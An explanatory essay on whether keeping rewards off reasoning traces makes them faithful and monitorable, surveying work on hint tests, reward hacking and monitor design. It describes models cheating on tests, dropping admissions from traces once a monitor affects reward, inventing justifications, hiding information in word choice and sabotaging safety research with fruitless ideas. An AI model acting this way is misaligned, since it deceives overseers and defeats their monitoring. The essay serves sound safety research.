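# Why shielding reasoning traces from optimization does not guarantee faithful reasoning

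## Reasoning traces, optimization pressure and faithfulness

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), is the text a language model writes before it gives its answer. AI developers use automated monitors, usually other language models, to check these traces for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test or sabotage code. Such a monitor is useful only if the trace at least partly reflects what the model is actually doing. Some developers therefore shield the trace during training, which means they don't reward or penalize the model for how its trace looks. Researchers disagree about whether shielding is enough to make the trace trustworthy.

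The question matters more now that some of the newest models have become harder to oversee through their reasoning traces. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI added that Astra can complete many more tasks without a reasoning trace than earlier models could. Tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also suggest that some newer models are harder to monitor.

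### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it passes all the text so far through its layers in order and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred passes, and a long reasoning trace before it can take thousands more.

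A transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only so many successive steps of work. The model can get past this limit by writing. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and a result from the last layers can get back to the first layers only through a token that the model writes down. The trace therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through it. Shorter chains don't have to, and partial results can also pass from the middle layers at one token to later layers at the next without being put into words.

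The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the benefit with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and defends the answer line by line. A reasoning model first lists candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), explains why two of them fit poorly, and answers "coffee bean". This trace may well record how the model reached its answer, but its wording does not rule out that the network already favored coffee when it finished processing the riddle, and that the pencil and the candle never had a real chance of being chosen.

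### The stages of training

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of human text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document, including those in which people explain, justify or argue. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model to imitate chosen examples, which for a reasoning model usually include worked traces. In preference training, people compare answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, and the language model learns to write answers that this model scores highly. Finally, in reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests, and the results determine its reward.

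DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published this last stage in unusual detail. The company took a base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning and had the model produce 16 outputs for each question. An output earned reward for a correct final answer, and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The training method then compared each output with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

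Suppose that 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and all of them follow the format. Each correct output then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely, including their traces, even though the trace itself is not scored. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew much longer and became hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese.

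### Three routes by which training shapes a trace

Optimization pressure reaches a trace most directly when the reward depends on the trace's text. DeepSeek used such rewards in its next model, R1. To stop the model from mixing languages, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. It also computed its safety reward on the entire response, including the reasoning. Other developers have gone further. According to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of models whose weights anyone can download, MiniMax trained the traces of its M1 model heavily against a reward model, and many developers do not disclose whether they do anything similar.

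Outcome reward, by contrast, strengthens whatever text tends to precede a correct result, as the arithmetic above shows. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace under this kind of training to the network's activations, the intermediate values that pass between its layers, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to the final answer. They argue that a trace may therefore contain things that training would have punished in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

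The remaining route is spillover, where training on the final output also changes the reasoning trace. DeepSeek computed its helpfulness reward for R1 on the final summary alone, to minimize interference with the reasoning. But the same weights produce both the summary and the trace, so training that makes the summary more pleasing can also change the trace. The forum post *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* describes a small trial in which Anthropic's model Claude was told to think about cute animals during a mathematics problem. Claude did so and then got the answer wrong. A reward for correct answers alone probably wouldn't teach a model to follow an instruction that ruins the answer. A plausible explanation, though the trial cannot confirm it, is that Claude learned to follow instructions in its answers and carried the habit into its trace.

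Supervised fine-tuning on traces does not fit neatly into this scheme, because the model imitates examples and receives no reward. It can have much the same effect as direct scoring when developers select the examples based on their text. According to the review of open-weight training, Alibaba's Qwen team removed traces that showed guesswork before training Qwen3 on the rest. A model that imitates the remaining traces learns to write reasoning that shows no guesswork, whether or not it is guessing.

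Suppose developers could shield reasoning traces perfectly, which real designs only approximate. They would not score traces directly, select example traces for what they reveal, or let training on answers affect the traces. They would still need pretraining to have a model at all, and outcome reward to make it good at reasoning. One problem is that two traces leading to the same correct answer would earn the same reward, even if only one described how the model got there. A perfect shield would therefore remove a reason for the trace to mislead without supplying a reason for it to be accurate.

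### Faithfulness and monitorability

A reasoning trace is faithful to the extent that it reports the factors and steps that actually produced the answer. No one can establish this from the text alone, because faithfulness is a relation between the text and the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a demanding test for a single step of a trace, which requires that the network's activations encode the step's content and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. No trace can be completely faithful. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a text describing every influence in full would amount to a transcript of the entire forward pass. They ask instead for the key factors, and concede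 that "key" is not well specified.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...". The monitor can draw on the model's trace, actions and outputs. Monitorability depends on the property, so a trace can be monitorable for cheating and useless for detecting bias. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, even a perfectly faithful trace in French is unmonitorable if the monitor can't read French.

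A reasoning trace can be unfaithful but still monitorable. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice chemistry question might find the answer key in its working folder and copy the listed answer, C. In its trace, the model mentions that the file lists C, then sets out a calculation that also arrives at C and presents it as the reason for the answer. The trace is unfaithful because the calculation did not determine the answer, since the model would have answered C even if the calculation had given B. An examiner checking for cheating can still monitor the trace, because any competent monitor will notice the mention of the file.

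Now suppose the model really does calculate, so that each line feeds the next and changing any line would change the answer. At one point it must choose between two defensible approximations, one leading to B and the other to C, and the key in the file leads it to choose the one that gives C. The trace gives a respectable chemical reason for the approximation and never mentions the file. The monitor finds nothing, even though the model took every step it wrote down. Researchers would disagree about whether to call this trace faithful, since its steps are genuine but it omits a cause, but the label makes no difference to the examiner.

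Researchers build hint tests on this pattern by planting a clue and checking whether the trace mentions it. Bürger and colleagues found something close to the second version of the story without planting a clue. They gave small open models a difficult medical diagnosis task and kept only the cases in which the model needed its trace, meaning it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without one. They then compared how often the model was right with and without a given patient attribute in the prompt. If a model were right in 50% of runs with the attribute and 40% without it, at least a fifth of the correct runs with the attribute would depend on it. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

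This is good evidence that a trace can be necessary for an answer and still omit part of what produced that answer. It is weaker evidence that such omissions are dangerous, because a patient's sex can be a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis, and because the method measures a rate across many runs and cannot identify which traces left something out.

Monitoring can also fail when the monitor can see the information it needs. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B, an open model, analyze computer code for security flaws, and asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It matched the human grade in 42% of the test cases, whereas always giving the most common grade would have matched it in 53%. Two human graders with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was hard but feasible.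 The researchers also had some evidence that the content of the trace was connected to the model's computation. When they suppressed the internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. The difference is modest, and Li and colleagues do not treat it as proof that the trace is faithful. They argue that a monitor's success or failure is not evidence of whether a trace is faithful.

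### The thesis

Stated exactly, the thesis is that shielding the trace is necessary for monitorability but not sufficient for it. Its proponents give three causes for the shortfall:

- A base model learns from human writing to produce explanations that sound right, and nothing in outcome reward need remove the habit.
- A model can do part of its work inside the network, and this unwritten computation leaves no words for a monitor to find.
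- A model can settle on an answer first and then write a trace that argues for it, which is post-hoc rationalization.

Shielding reasoning traces during training does not logically entail that they match the model's computation, which is what faithfulness requires. Neither shielding nor faithfulness entails monitorability, which also depends on the monitor. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) comes close to providing one. It studied grade-school mathematics with no adversary, no monitor and no pressure on the trace, and found that correct answers often came with invalid derivations, more often on harder problems. An invalid derivation can still be faithful, since a model may reason badly, write that reasoning down and reach the right answer by luck. But when correct answers regularly follow invalid steps, it is harder to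 believe that those steps produced them.

The claim that shielding is necessary is empirical. It holds only if rewards on the trace make misbehavior harder to detect, which may be true of some rewards and not others. DeepSeek's language reward made traces easier for people to read, which seems to help a monitor. Korbak and colleagues warn against direct scoring, but also allow that supervising the reasoning process might lead a model to reason more safely. The claim that shielding is always necessary is therefore too strong. It is easier to defend for rewards that bear on the content a monitor is looking for.

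The three causes also raise mostly empirical questions. Because of how a forward pass works, some computation goes unwritten, but how much serious reasoning fits into it varies between models and has to be measured. Experiments are also needed to find out whether pretraining really teaches misleading explanation and how often a trace merely defends a settled answer. How much the whole argument matters in practice is an empirical question too, because traces can be faithful nearly every time even if shielding them doesn't guarantee it.

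## The case for keeping rewards off the reasoning trace

Keeping rewards off the reasoning trace avoids favoring traces that conceal a plan to cheat. When developers reward only results, a trace that openly describes the plan earns as much as one that conceals it, provided both lead to the same answer. If developers penalize the admission, the trace that conceals the plan earns more.

### The trace as a hidden variable

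Korbak and colleagues put the argument in terms of latent variables, which is the statistician's name for quantities that influence what we observe but that nobody observes or scores directly. Call the task x, the trace z and the answer y, and let R(y) be the reward for the answer. Training on outcomes tries to increase the average reward:

average reward = sum over all z and y of P(z given x) × P(y given x and z) × R(y)

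The first factor is the probability that the model writes the trace z, and the second is the probability that it then gives the answer y. The trace affects the total only through its effect on the answer.

Suppose a model can't solve a programming task and copies the expected test results into its code. In one trace it writes that it is faking the results, and in another it describes the same lines as an ordinary design choice. Both traces lead to the same program and so get the same reward, R(y), which means training strengthens both. Suppose the developer then adds a score for the trace, S(z), which is lower when the model admits to faking. Training will shift probability from the candid trace to the evasive one, even if the program stays the same.

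Korbak and colleagues contrast reasoning models with the older practice of prompting an ordinary chatbot to think step by step. The chatbot's reasoning was part of its answer, so training pushed the reasoning to look helpful and harmless, like the rest of the answer. Reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate text, which developers can leave unscored.

Outcome reward favors neither candid nor evasive traces, so anyone arguing for shielding traces also needs a reason to expect them to be informative.

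### Why a model would reason in the open

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, which they call necessity and propensity. Necessity applies to tasks that a model cannot complete without using its trace as working memory. They add that people can by default understand what the model writes there, because pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. The network's design would not stop a model from giving the same words a private meaning.

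This matters for safety if the worst behavior takes a lot of planning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks do, especially sabotage and a model copying itself out of its developer's control, which both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave open whether the most serious harms in general require difficult reasoning. They also accept that a hard task forces only some of the reasoning into the trace, so a model could write down the harmless part and keep the incriminating part inside the network.

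Propensity is a model's tendency to think aloud even when the task does not require it. Researchers have seen models write "Let's hack" before hacking and "Let's sabotage" before sabotaging, and one model explained that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. None of these remarks seems to have been necessary for the actions.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some evidence that this tendency is hard for a model to suppress. OpenAI gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a relevant keyword. The leading models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them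 someone was monitoring the trace raised compliance only slightly.

OpenAI found that a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, became more than ten times less compliant with instructions about how to write its reasoning over the course of reinforcement learning. The hidden-variable argument roughly predicts this, since rewarding correct mathematics does not encourage a model to keep its working in lowercase. However, larger models complied somewhat more, and OpenAI does not know why compliance is so low or whether it will stay low. Avoiding a keyword on request is also only a proxy for hiding a plan. These results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports is substantially less monitorable.

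The trial in which Claude thought about cute animals on request, and got its mathematics wrong, seems to weaken the case for shielding traces. But *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* now includes a note that accidental training on traces probably explains most of what the post observed. If so, the trial shows what happens to a trace under direct pressure and is little evidence about shielded ones.

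Direct pressure probably threatens propensity more than necessity. A model that needs a page of working to solve a problem loses reward if it stops writing the page, but a model that writes "Let's hack" can drop the remark and still carry out the hack. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of today's monitorability comes from each source. If most of it comes from propensity, even modest rewards on the trace could make models much harder to monitor.

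### When the monitor's verdict becomes the reward

The main experimental support comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how developers score a task instead of doing the task as intended. Their results suggested that a monitor that reads traces can catch more reward hacking than one that sees only the model's actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later described reading traces as potentially "far more effective" than watching actions and outputs alone.

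Baker and colleagues then made the model's reward depend partly on such a monitor's assessment of the trace. Summarizing the result in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, Korbak says that using the monitor as a reward model compromises monitorability. A model trained this way can keep misbehaving while leaving the incriminating thoughts out of its trace.

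Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task that it cannot solve honestly. Ten attempts fail, five cheat and admit it in the trace, and one cheats without admitting it. All six cheats pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the failures earn 0. Under the advantage formula from DeepSeek's training, each cheat has an advantage of about 1.3 and each failure about −0.8, so training encourages cheating, most of it admitted.

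Now the developer takes away the reward whenever the monitor finds an admission. The five open cheats earn 0, like the failures, so the silent cheat is the only attempt that earns anything. Its advantage rises to about 3.9, while the other 15 attempts each get about −0.3. Training strengthens silent cheating three times as much per attempt as it did before the monitor affected the reward. Over time the monitor will raise fewer alarms, and a developer who looks only at the alarms will conclude that the cheating is going away.

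The outcome would be less bad if the model sometimes solved the task honestly. An honest solution would also earn 1, so the penalty might push the model toward honest work as well as toward leaving its cheating out of the trace. But an undetected cheat earns the same reward as an honest solution, so the result depends on which of the two the model finds more easily. Honest solutions are rarest on the hardest tasks, where a model also has the most to gain by cheating.

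Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the experiment by Baker and colleagues. He wrote in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies* that people had speculated since at least 2023 that training bad thoughts out of the trace would produce hidden bad thoughts, and that the experiment had now shown this in a realistic setting. Korbak and colleagues say that researchers still lack a good understanding of which kinds and amounts of optimization pressure make a trace much harder to monitor. A penalty for admitting to cheating is close to the worst case, because it targets the sentence that would reveal the cheating to a monitor.

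In an online discussion of Kokotajlo's ideas, the alignment researcher Abram Demski questioned how useful a warning from the trace is if developers have promised not to train on it. Demski compared the unscored trace to a canary in a coal mine. It can warn a developer that a model has learned to deceive, but then the developer has to discard the model, and a company with money at stake may find excuses not to. For that reason Demski suggested, with "very low confidence", that other companies should not copy OpenAI in leaving the trace out of safety training.

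Instead of discarding the model, developers can block a suspicious response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review, as Korbak and colleagues mention. They can also return to an earlier version of the model or repair the flaw in the task that let cheating earn reward. But if developers keep fixing the flaws that models mention in their traces, the flaws that models exploit without mentioning remain in the next training run. Korbak and colleagues call this evolutionary pressure, and it can build up over many runs even if developers never apply rewards to the traces.

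### Ways to build the shield

The simplest design is a rule against scoring the trace. OpenAI describes an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its leading reasoning models. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes a stricter version from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Under his rule, developers would train only on the final output, never on the method that produced it or on any technique they use to analyze that method. This would also rule out, for example, a reward based on a tool that reads the network's activations.

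The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, takes a milder position. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". The Forum allows that other considerations could override this preference, such as the benefits of process supervision, in which developers reward good reasoning steps as well as good results. Process supervision might make models safer even if it made their traces less informative.

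A rule against rewarding or penalizing the reasoning trace prevents direct optimization of it, but does not cover supervised fine-tuning unless the developer also applies the rule to the choice of examples. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risks of misaligned AI, points out a related gap. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, and a new model may inherit uninformative traces from them.

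The grader in reinforcement learning is often another language model, which reads a transcript and scores it. If the transcript includes the reasoning trace, the trace can sway the grader even when the grader's instructions mention only the answer. A stronger design removes the trace before grading and computes every reward from the output alone. This prevents developers from accidentally scoring the trace directly, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have found happened in their training.

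The trace can also affect rewards less directly, through human raters. If raters see the trace while they compare two answers, a disturbing line in it may lower their opinion of the answer. A reward model trained on their judgments will then partly reflect that reaction, even though it never reads a trace. Hiding traces from raters prevents this.

People who support shielding reasoning traces disagree about whether to hide them from the public as well. Publishing traces would let outsiders spot problems, but it would also give companies a commercial and legal reason to clean up what their models write. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend disclosure, so that developers can put faithful reasoning first without outside pressure to sanitize it. Kokotajlo would show traces to users, with a few exceptions, and hopes that both this and keeping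 traces "pure" could become standard practice.

None of these measures stops spillover, because the same weights still produce both the trace and the answer. Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal addresses this by using two models. The Shoggoth does the reasoning, and the Face reads that reasoning and writes the answer for the user. Developers train the Face to be polite and presentable, but do no alignment training on the reasoning. If the Face learns to leave out an embarrassing fact, only the Face's weights change. A reader can then notice the omission by comparing the answer with the more candid trace.

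*Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* mentions later work by other researchers, who found that penalizing a phrase in a model's normal output also removed it from the trace, and that training two separate models helped with this. But with two models, it is hard to know which one to correct when an answer is wrong, and running the system means switching between them.

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, discussed a variant in which developers would train only the Face and leave the Shoggoth unchanged, so that rewards for presentation never reach the model that reasons. Demski, in *All of abramdemski's Comments + Replies*, replied that even if training did not teach the Shoggoth to deceive, it would still teach it to think thoughts that help a deceptive Face succeed. This can happen whenever the reasoning model learns from results that the Face helps to produce. If the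 Face gets more reward by flattering users, a Shoggoth that works out how to flatter them gets more reward too. This reasoning might appear openly in its trace, as intended, but the model would still have learned the skill. Demski worried that later attempts to align that model would remove some of the deception and hide the rest.

Greenblatt agreed that the Face could cause problems by influencing the reasoning model's training, but expected that a fairly weak model could serve as the Face. A weak Face would be less able to scheme without help from reasoning that a monitor can read.

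The remaining part of Kokotajlo's design, a paraphraser, addresses a problem that outcome reward can create even without spillover. Training on results strengthens every pattern in the trace that helps the model reach the right answer, whether or not people can read it. In principle, a model could learn to store information in its choice of synonyms while its sentences still looked normal. Demski noted that rewarding readable traces would not solve this, because a readable trace can still contain such a code.

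A paraphraser is a second model that rewrites a passage of the reasoning model's output in different words. The reasoning model then continues from the rewritten version and never sees its original wording again. The rewrite preserves the passage's meaning but should remove any information the model stored in its choice of words. Demski argued that this works only if the paraphraser draws on a wide range of alternative wordings and cannot be steered by the text it reads.

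Thane Ruthenis, another participant in these discussions, doubted that a paraphraser would separate a model's hidden reasoning from its official reasoning, because the model might tie both to the same ordinary sentences. Rewording would then preserve both or break both. After an exchange with Kokotajlo, Ruthenis conceded that the paraphraser would force any hidden scheming to fit within a single forward pass.

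Kokotajlo describes a kind of sabotage that a paraphraser would miss. A model working on safety research could try to make the research fail by pursuing one sensible but fruitless idea after another and reporting that it is not making much progress. The trace would contain no hidden code for the paraphraser to destroy. The bias would lie in which ideas the model chose to pursue, and a good paraphrase would preserve it.

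The evidence that paraphrasing is practical is encouraging but incomplete. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, found that training a model on paraphrased traces did not hurt its performance. Kokotajlo wanted a tougher test, in which the paraphraser rewrites the trace while the model is still reasoning. Roger replied that a drop in performance on that test would be hard to interpret. Cutting a trace into passages had already reduced performance in Roger's work, and repeated paraphrasing could garble ordinary reasoning that contained no hidden code.

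### How much the view claims

In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues call monitoring imperfect and recommend it only in addition to other safety research. They expect some misbehavior to go unnoticed and warn that future models may learn to obscure their reasoning deliberately. They also write that if supervising the reasoning process made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, developers might decide that the loss of monitorability was justified. They call it plausible, "though far from clear", that such supervision could improve alignment substantially.

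In the talk, Korbak says traces are not always faithful but may be "faithful enough" in many of the cases that matter. Korbak also thinks people overstate unfaithfulness because researchers often test models on questions they can answer without a trace. Kokotajlo compares current reasoning models to a child who has learned arithmetic by counting aloud on their fingers. The child could do the sums silently with a little more practice, but until then an observer can mostly follow along. Kokotajlo expects this advantage to weaken as models improve and does not expect it to last until superintelligence.

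Redwood Research distinguishes two things that developers might lose by scoring traces: early evidence that a model has bad goals, if it stops mentioning them, and the ability to catch a harmful action as the model plans it. The first loss could occur without the second, because a model that no longer mentions its goals may still need to write down the steps of an attack. Keeping rewards off the trace is therefore useful even when a monitor would still catch the attack.

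A trace that has been under no optimization pressure is not necessarily honest, though words such as "pure", or the Frontier Model Forum's "authenticity", can suggest that it is. Models that confess can give the same impression. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure, and observed that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later found that it had scored some traces by accident, which complicates the comparison. Even if it had not, the confessions would show only that those models sometimes write down bad intentions, not how often a model has such intentions and writes nothing about them. Korbak and colleagues do not claim that a trace under no pressure is honest. They write that where a task does not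 require thinking aloud, a clean trace "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

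## The case that an unrewarded trace can still mislead

Since outcome reward does not depend on what the trace discloses, other things decide whether a model mentions what led it to its answer.

Suppose a model takes a multiple-choice test in which every prompt contains a hint to the answer. Two versions of the model rely on the hint, and both then choose the right option 90% of the time. One version writes that the prompt points to C and that it is choosing C for that reason. The other writes a plausible argument for C that never mentions the hint. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average rewards are:

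candid version: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

silent version: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Training on this reward does not favor either version, but adding a small length penalty can favor the shorter one. Developers sometimes subtract a little reward for each token because long traces are expensive to produce. At 0.0001 per token, the version that omits a 20-token admission earns 0.002 more reward if the traces are otherwise equally long.

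The effect of a 0.002 difference in reward depends on how training uses the reward. DeepSeek's advantage formula divides by the spread of rewards within a group of outputs. In a group of 16 with two wrong answers, the admission lowers an output's advantage by only about 0.006. But at 90% accuracy, nearly one group in five contains no wrong answers, and rewards within those groups differ only because of length. If half the outputs in such a group include the admission and all are otherwise identical in length, those with the admission have an advantage of −1 and the rest have an advantage of 1. Real traces vary in length for many other reasons, which reduces the effect. If the typical variation is 500 tokens, the admission changes the advantage by only about 0.04.

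Without such a penalty, the model's earlier habits determine how often it makes an admission. If 30% of its correct answers included one before training, rewarding all correct answers equally gives no particular reason to expect a higher share afterwards. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a technical document published with the model in 2025, suggests why a model might leave things out. It may give an incomplete account of its reasoning, as people often do, or find a full account difficult or inefficient to write. Training on human preferences may also spill over and teach it to omit undesirable reasoning.

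Under this argument, outcome reward will not correct a trace that misleads by omission as long as the omission leaves the answer unchanged. It does not follow that a shielded trace will mislead.

### What the hint tests found

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this example in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025). They ran hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

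To establish that a model had used a hint, the researchers asked each question twice, once with the hint and once without. They kept only the cases in which the model switched from another option to the one the hint suggested. Since the prompts differed only in the hint, it probably caused the switch, although a model's answers also vary somewhat by chance. The disclosure rate is then:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose trace names the hint as a cause / all switched answers

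If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the traces mention its influence, the disclosure rate is 25%. Across the six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25% and R1 averaged 39%.

The averages conceal large differences between hints. Anthropic had published a breakdown for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the system card two months earlier, with similar overall results:

| Type of hint | How the prompt suggests an answer | Disclosure on MMLU | Disclosure on GPQA |
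|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user or a Stanford professor favors it | 67% | 55% |
| Consistency | The model seems to have given it in the previous turn | 2% | 0% |
| Visual pattern | Correct options in the worked examples share a letter or a symbol | 39% | 11% |
| Metadata | Data tags attached to the question contain it | 20% | 6% |
| Reward hacking | Grading code shows which option will pass | 0% | 0% |
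| Unethical information | A message offers it as the product of unauthorized access | 52% | 42% |

Claude often mentioned a professor's opinion but never mentioned the grading code. Mentions of the grading code would be much more useful to a monitor looking for cheating. Chen and colleagues found that Claude disclosed hints like the one about unauthorized access 41% of the time, and R1 did so 19% of the time.

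Traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Disclosure was also less frequent on harder questions.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether outcome reward would increase disclosure of hints. They expected that training on difficult mathematics and coding problems would make Claude rely more on its trace and so mention hints more often. Disclosure initially rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on the other, relative to its starting rate, but then leveled off. Even with much more training, it did not exceed 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that models trained on outcomes disclose hints more often than models trained with rewards based on the trace, but that their disclosure still levels off well short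 of complete.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is even closer to the example of the two versions. They trained Claude in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and rewarded it for choosing that answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the settings, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and it often made up a justification for the wrong answer. For instance, when asked which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk, a model given a hint toward fish might write at length about the dangers of fish and never mention the hint.

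In these settings, the model earned the same reward whether or not it disclosed its cheating, and it stayed silent. The argument implies this result for a model that rarely disclosed such hints to begin with. The models that wrote "Let's hack" before hacking did disclose their cheating. One likely reason is that cheating on a programming task takes several steps, which a model may plan in its trace, whereas copying a letter from the prompt takes almost no work.

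Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were contrived, that they tested only two models, and that the questions did not require a trace. Critics add that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

The rates also depend heavily on the wording of the hints and on who judges the traces. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models with the same six types of hint, worded more explicitly. The models disclosed between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed their answers. R1 disclosed 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to the more explicit hints, a more generous definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in two ways, the overall disclosure rates were 69.7% and 82.6%, and the rates for sycophancy hints were 53.9% and 97.3%.

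The 25% and 39% figures are therefore not fixed properties of reasoning models. But even the best model in Young's tests left out one in ten of the hints that influenced its answers, and R1 left out one in four.

Young's tests also offer some support for shielding traces from optimization. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. Developers train answers to please readers, so we would expect roughly this gap if rewarding presentation discourages disclosure. But the gap could also arise because answers are shorter than traces and users rarely ask for an account of every influence.

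### The broader argument against trusting traces

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most general version of the case in their position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which first appeared in 2025. They argue that reasoning traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a model reached its answer. Rewards play only a small part in their argument. A transformer does many things in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of words. To find the square root of 144, a network might at once recall the fact, carry out a procedure and match the question to similar ones. The trace will usually describe only one of these. Shielding doesn't remove this mismatch, because it comes from how the network computes.

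Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace:

- Its steps must make a difference to the answer.
- The answer must depend on the reasoning.
- The trace must include every critical cause.
- The reasoning must be sound.

The last condition fits awkwardly with the others, because Barez and colleagues also write that a faithful trace need not strictly meet it.

They sort the failures in earlier research into three classes. In bias-driven rationalization, something in the prompt influences the model's answer, but the trace gives other reasons for it. Besides Chen and colleagues, their main example is a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues. The prompt included example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, even to wrong answers, and their explanations never mentioned it. Accuracy fell by as much as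 36%.

In silent error correction, a model makes a mistake in the trace and later corrects it without saying so. For example, it might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, to compute the perimeter. The answer must have come partly from something other than the written steps. A careful reader can at least notice the discrepancy in the text.

A latent shortcut may not show in the trace. Researchers who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the example is weaker evidence about traces written before an answer.

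Barez and colleagues call bias-driven rationalization "actively misleading", but they consider a trace with a latent shortcut less serious, describing it as "lossy, not false". The argument from parallel computation gives a good reason to expect every trace to be incomplete, but an incomplete trace can still include the influence that a monitor is meant to detect. The case that traces mislead about important influences therefore rests mainly on experiments such as the hint tests.

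The harm an incomplete trace does also depends on how people use it. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning. It labeled 21.7% of them as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, it labeled 14 of 35 this way. Barez and colleagues still support using traces for communication and monitoring, but want researchers to verify them before treating them as explanations.

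Barez and colleagues also reject the idea that better training will solve the problem, and write that there is no evidence that training for performance encourages faithful explanation. That seems too strong. Chen and colleagues saw disclosure rise before it leveled off. Barez and colleagues also cite a study by James Chua and Owain Evans in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot built on the same base model. R1 went through several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of outcome reward, but it suggests that some part of training a reasoning model can greatly increase disclosure.

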